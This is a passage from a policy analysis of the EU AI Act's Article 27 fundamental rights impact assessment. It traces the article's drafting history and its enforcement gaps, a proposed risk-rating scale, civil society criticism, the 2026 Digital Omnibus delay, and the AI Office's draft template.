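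Article 27 is stronger than Parliament's text in one respect, though. Parliament's Article 29a required deployers to notify the authority while preparing the assessment, but it did not expressly require them to submit the results, and it exempted small and medium-sized firms from the notification. Article 27 has no exception for small firms, so even a small lender must submit its completed template.

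National law largely determines whether an authority can punish a deployer that ignores Article 27. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of certain articles. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, a law firm's copy of the provision, lists among these the general duties of deployers under Article 26, but not Article 27. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which includes the 2026 amendments, adds some duties under Article 25 and still omits Article 27.

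Member states can set their own penalties for such breaches, so a bank that never writes a FRIA faces whatever penalty its own country has set. A deployer that gives an authority false or incomplete information in reply to a request does risk an EU-wide fine, of up to €7.5 million or, for a company, 1% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The FRIA duty can be enforced indirectly against a city council, because Article 26 requires public authorities to register their use, and registration includes the FRIA summary.

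Article 27 met the letter's request for coordination with the DPIA more fully than most of its other requests. Where a DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA "shall complement" it, which spares the deployer from assessing the same thing twice. The 2024 wording did not settle whether the result should be one document or two, a question the 2026 amendments addressed. Article 27 does not mention the risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, which the signatories had also wanted to include in the same framework.

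### Three deployers under both texts

The table compares the two versions for a city welfare office that uses AI to decide on benefits, a bank that scores loan applicants, and a retail chain that screens job applicants. All three are too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises, and their uses of AI are on the Annex III list.

| | Article 29a (Parliament, 2023) | Article 27 (adopted in 2024) |
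|---|---|---|
| **City welfare office** | Writes a FRIA. Notifies the authority and stakeholders, and allows six weeks for responses. Publishes a summary. | Writes a FRIA. Sends the results to the authority. Publishes a summary. |
| **Bank** | Writes a FRIA. Notifies the authority and stakeholders, and allows six weeks for responses. Publishes nothing. | Writes a FRIA. Sends the results to the authority. Publishes nothing. |
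| **Retail chain** | Writes a FRIA. Notifies the authority and stakeholders, and allows six weeks for responses. Publishes nothing. | Has no FRIA duty. |

Parliament's version would also have barred all three from using the system if they could not produce a plan to mitigate the harm.

Under Article 27, a benefit claimant can look up the city's entry in the database and read what the office thought could go wrong. A loan applicant has no way to look up the bank's results, although the authority has them on file. A rejected job applicant could find the screening tool in the database, because its provider has to register it, but the entry doesn't name the private companies that use it.

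The retailer must still follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. Applicants can complain to the market surveillance authority, and the retailer may also need to carry out a DPIA. But if the city council used the same tool to fill its own vacancies, it would have to write a FRIA, so someone who applied to both employers would get more protection from the council.

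### Was the narrower text reasonable?

Wolters Kluwer noted that many organisations may be unable to understand a high-risk system's risks and assess them for each fundamental right. If so, requiring nine elements and a six-week consultation might have produced a lot of copied paperwork, and a short questionnaire that deployers actually complete could be more useful. There is also a case for starting with public bodies, because a welfare claimant cannot switch to a different provider and the Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public authorities directly when they apply EU law.

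These are good reasons for a shorter assessment and for strict rules on the state, but not for leaving out private employers. A national retail chain has more lawyers and more bargaining power with its software supplier than a small town does, yet only the town has to write a FRIA for a hiring tool.

### Did the letter make a difference?

Several groups claim credit for the FRIA. ECNL attributed the December deal to two years of advocacy with its partners in the EDRi coalition. AlgorithmWatch credited civil society organisations, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*. The joint analysis that Amnesty published and the paper by Day and colleagues both state that the groups "successfully convinced" the EU institutions of the need for FRIAs. The two accounts are not independent, because Karolina Iwańska of ECNL contributed to both.

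The civil society groups have a better claim to the idea itself than the academics, because they had campaigned for it since 2021 and Parliament had adopted it three months before the academics wrote. The Council had also begun to change its position by July 2023, according to Agence Europe. When the presidency explained the change in November, it cited the need for a deal with Parliament and mentioned no outside campaign.

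The letter may still have helped Parliament's negotiators in the autumn to resist the Council's attempt to limit the duty to public authorities. The inclusion of banks and insurers fits the requests of the signatories, the equality bodies and the sixty civil society organisations, but no public record of the talks seems to connect it to any of them. The final Act mostly required less than Parliament's text on the points where the signatories wanted the negotiators to go beyond it, such as wider public summaries.

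## Article 27 since its adoption

When the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, the public bodies, banks and insurers covered by Article 27 had about two years to prepare. They knew the six topics their assessments had to cover, but they had no official form and no scale for rating how serious a risk was, which the academics had asked for in their letter. A month later, one of the letter's initiators proposed one.

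### A scale for judging harm

Mantelero's 2024 paper on a model template divides the assessment into three stages. The deployer first plans the assessment by describing the system, the setting, the people affected and the rights at stake, then analyses the risk to each right, and finally chooses measures to reduce the risks.

The second stage contains the missing parameters. For each right, the deployer rates the likelihood and severity of harm. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, the share of the affected group that could suffer it. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to undo it. Each rating has four levels, from low to very high.

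Take the welfare office whose fraud-detection tool wrongly flags single mothers more often than other claimants. With invented ratings, its assessment of the risk to non-discrimination might go like this:

1. **Probability:** the tool made this mistake repeatedly in trials, so the office chooses "high".
2. **Exposure:** the tool screens most single mothers who claim benefits, so this is also high. Together, the two ratings make the likelihood high.
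3. **Gravity:** a wrong flag can stop the money a family needs for rent, which the office rates as high.
4. **Effort:** the claimant has to appeal and wait months for a decision, so this is high too, and so is the severity.
5. **Overall risk:** high likelihood and high severity give a high risk.

The office then assesses the risk to other rights. The risk to privacy might be low if the tool uses only data that the office already holds. Averaging that with a high risk to another right would produce a medium risk, which is accurate for neither. Mantelero's later guidance rules out such averages and uses no numeric scores, according to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026).

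If the office requires a caseworker to check every flag before a payment stops, fewer families will lose money by mistake, and the office can then reassess the risk.

Two careful people could still disagree about whether a wait of several months is "high" or "very high". Severity is the harder half of the problem, and Malgieri and Cristiana Santos devoted their 2025 paper to it. An office can count wrong flags in a trial, but a trial can't measure how bad it is to lose a right. The main benefit of the scale is that the office has to write down its reasons, so an outsider can see which ones to dispute.

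The later guidance, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), appeared in May 2026. Mantelero wrote it with support from the Commission's research department, for EU-funded researchers and the experts who review the ethics of their work. It covers the role of participation and how to combine a FRIA with an ethics review. According to a legal notice at the front, it is not official EU guidance, so a bank or city council has no duty to follow it.

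Catalonia's data protection authority has turned a similar approach into software. In October 2026 it released a free program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). It runs on an ordinary computer, which should help small towns that cannot afford a consultant. The program is too new for anyone to know whether it leads to better assessments. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is a 64-page Catalan form for organisations that need both a DPIA and a FRIA. Its length may discourage deployers who hoped for a short questionnaire.

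### Practice and criticism in 2025

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) studied how organisations were assessing high-risk AI before the rules applied. It interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in several member states, including Germany and Ireland. The interviews can show how people approach these assessments, but they are a poor guide to how common each approach is.

The Agency concluded that organisations needed clear and consistent guidance so that their assessments would protect all fundamental rights, not only privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. This fits what Lawrence-Archer had written about DPIAs in 2023. A welfare office that looked only at those three rights could overlook a claimant's right to social assistance, or to a fair hearing when it stops a payment.

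The Agency also wanted the Commission and national authorities to monitor how providers used the "filter", the rule that lets them declare that an Annex III system is not high-risk. It recommended investing in studies and tests of AI systems in high-risk areas, which would help deployers because they can hardly estimate how likely a harm is if nobody has measured it.

In April 2025, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) published ten recommendations for FRIAs. It welcomed the plan for an official template and said its members were particularly well placed to advise.

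The most detailed criticism came from Spain. Russo Botero and Scott worked with the consumer federation CECU and IA Ciudadana, a coalition of 17 organisations, on *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). They feared that a FRIA would be a self-assessment that fed a "tick box culture". One of their examples is RisCanvi, a protocol that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend and to inform decisions on parole and temporary release. Outside audits of data samples found that it tended to overestimate risk and that people with mental health or addiction problems fared worse. For years, the authorities did not tell prisoners about the assessment or its consequences.

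RisCanvi is a good test of Article 27. A prison service could truthfully enter "prisoners" as the affected group, describe how its staff oversee the scores and submit the form without noticing the problem the auditors found. Prisoners, their lawyers or a psychiatric nurse would have been more likely to notice it.

Russo Botero and Scott therefore wanted affected groups and outside experts to take part and have real influence on the result. The deployer would have to address their concerns, explain its decisions and be prepared to abandon the system if it could not justify the interference with people's rights. It would also have to document the discussions so that others could review and challenge the outcome. Russo Botero and Scott accepted that participation would need extra funding.

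### A later start

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. The EU institutions reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 27 would have begun to apply.

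The Omnibus moved the start date of all the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including the FRIA, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That is a delay of 16 months, although several summaries give 15.

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They said that keeping the original date would therefore have raised the cost of compliance too much, and that the amendments would not reduce the protection of fundamental rights.

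Civil society groups opposed the delay. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine organisations, called instead for timely guidance and properly resourced authorities. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) described the postponement as the most consequential change. ECNL also complained that the Commission had invited mainly companies to the meetings where it prepared the proposal, and had not properly assessed the effect on fundamental rights.

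The official reasons justify the delay better for providers than for deployers. A provider may well need a technical standard to show that its system is accurate or robust, but a city council can work out whom its welfare tool could harm without one. The council does need a form to fill in and an authority to send it to, and in August 2026 the AI Office had not published even a draft of the form. So there was a practical case for delaying Article 27, but the Commission's own lateness was part of the problem, which supports EDRi's argument.

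For deployers of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act will apply only after a significant change in the system's design. The 2024 Act already had such a rule, and the Omnibus moved its cut-off date along with the start date. EDRi and ECNL warned that providers might now rush systems to market to escape the rules.

The preamble extends the exemption to later copies of the same model. If a provider launches a credit-scoring product in 2026 and a bank buys and first uses it in 2029, with the design unchanged, the bank could apparently argue that it owes no FRIA. This makes little sense for an assessment meant to examine the deployer's own use. The preamble's reference to providers' need for time leaves some room for a narrower reading, but its wording on putting existing models into service is broad.

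Providers and deployers of older systems intended for use by public authorities have only a temporary exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030. If RisCanvi counts as high-risk, as Russo Botero and Scott expect, the prison service might not have to assess it until 21 years after introducing it.

### Reusing a data protection assessment

The Omnibus also rewrote the rule for deployers that have already carried out a DPIA. In the 2024 version, the FRIA had to "complement" the DPIA. Under the new paragraph 4, if the DPIA already meets an obligation in Article 27, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections in its FRIA or copy them in. Paragraph 5 requires the AI Office to allow for this in the template. The preamble does not explain either change.

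This is a step towards the coordination between the two assessments that the letter's signatories wanted. It also mostly settles whether a deployer needs one document or two. The deployer must have a FRIA, which can include parts of the DPIA. For example, a bank might copy its DPIA's description of the loan applicants whose data it processes, then write a new section on whether its scoring model disadvantages people from certain districts.

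According to ECNL, industry groups proposed removing the FRIA altogether, and there was a risk during the negotiations that the DPIA would in effect replace it. ECNL was content with the final wording. It had itself recommended cross-references in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, a five-phase guide it wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, mainly for public authorities.

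EDRi was more worried, although ECNL had contributed to its paper. EDRi accepted that cross-references could avoid duplicate work, but feared that deployers would claim their DPIA covered everything and skip the rest of the fundamental rights impact assessment.

A deployer that did this would be breaking the law, because paragraph 4 applies only to obligations that the DPIA "already" meets. The breach might go unnoticed, since the Omnibus does not expressly require the deployer to attach the DPIA when it submits the template. An official could receive a page of references to a document that is not in the file. The AI Office could largely prevent this by having deployers attach or copy any section they rely on.

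### Access and enforcement

Some amendments in the Omnibus affect the role of public authorities, which the signatories had wanted to involve. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents produced under the Act. The Omnibus requires them to request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay and ask the deployer for them if necessary. EDRi objected that this indirect route would slow independent oversight.

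The objection is weaker for completed FRIAs than for other documents, because the authority should already have them. An equality body investigating a bank could ask the authority for the bank's FRIA without the bank's cooperation. Delays would be more likely if it also wanted the DPIA that the FRIA refers to, or the bank's internal test results. The equality body could still ask the bank directly if other laws give it that power.

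The Omnibus also reduced what the public can learn about providers that use the filter. The Commission had proposed ending their duty to register. Parliament and the Council kept the duty, but the public entry no longer includes the provider's reasons or the list of countries where the system is available. Authorities can still request the provider's full assessment. Journalists and campaign groups that suspect a provider of avoiding the high-risk rules for a hiring tool will find it harder to build a case. The Fundamental Rights Agency had called for closer monitoring only months earlier.

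Enforcement became stricter for a small group of deployers. The AI Office now supervises AI embedded in very large online platforms, and certain systems built on general-purpose AI models where companies in the same group developed both the model and the system. Its powers extend to deployers within the same group of companies, and it can fine them for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them. That would include Article 27, which is missing from the Act's ordinary list of fines. Most city councils and banks will remain under national supervision.

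### The draft template

The AI Office published its draft template on 16 November 2026, more than three months after Article 27's original start date. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, describes a questionnaire that guides deployers through the six topics in Article 27. The Fundamental Rights Agency contributed to the template, and the Commission will turn the final version into an online tool.

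The questionnaire comes with a draft explanatory notice, which gives guidance on which deployers need to carry out a FRIA, when they must do it and how their duty relates to the provider's. The guidance on who is covered matters to a private school or housing company that cannot tell whether it provides a "public service" under the Act. The guidance on timing is relevant to a bank that buys an old model in 2029. The notice cannot change the law, but a company that ignores it will be expected to explain why.

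Deployers will have to use the final template to prepare the assessment and to notify the authority of the results, so the wording of its questions is unusually important. Mantelero's scale, the Catalan program and the ECNL guide can help a deployer think, but it has to submit the official form. If deployers are asked only whether the system poses a risk to non-discrimination, they can answer "low" and move on. Asking which groups they had compared and what they had found would require more work from them.

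However, the template cannot add duties that Article 27 lacks, so it cannot require a bank to consult its customers, publish the result or give up a system whose risks the bank cannot justify. Russo Botero and Scott's proposals on these points would take effect only if the law changed or deployers chose to do more than the law requires.

The AI Office has more freedom over what it asks. Since the Act's preamble suggests consultation, the Office could ask deployers whom they consulted and what they changed as a result. A prison service could answer that it consulted nobody, but the authority would then have a record of that. Asking for reasons would also address part of Russo Botero and Scott's objection to assessments that consist only of closed questions.

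The Commission wants to test the template before adopting it. It invited deployers that will be subject to Article 27 to volunteer by 4 December 2026 and apply the draft to one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, the AI Office will choose a balanced mix of uses, organisations and countries. The test should show whether a small lender can understand the questions and how long they take to answer. This would provide some evidence about the cost that industry and campaigners argued over in 2023.

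Having volunteers complete the form is a weaker test of whether it identifies the right risks, since they will be assessing themselves. The AI Office could also give some of the completed forms to people affected by the systems, or to an equality body, and ask what is missing. Either way, those groups can comment on the draft in a public consultation that runs until 15 January 2027.
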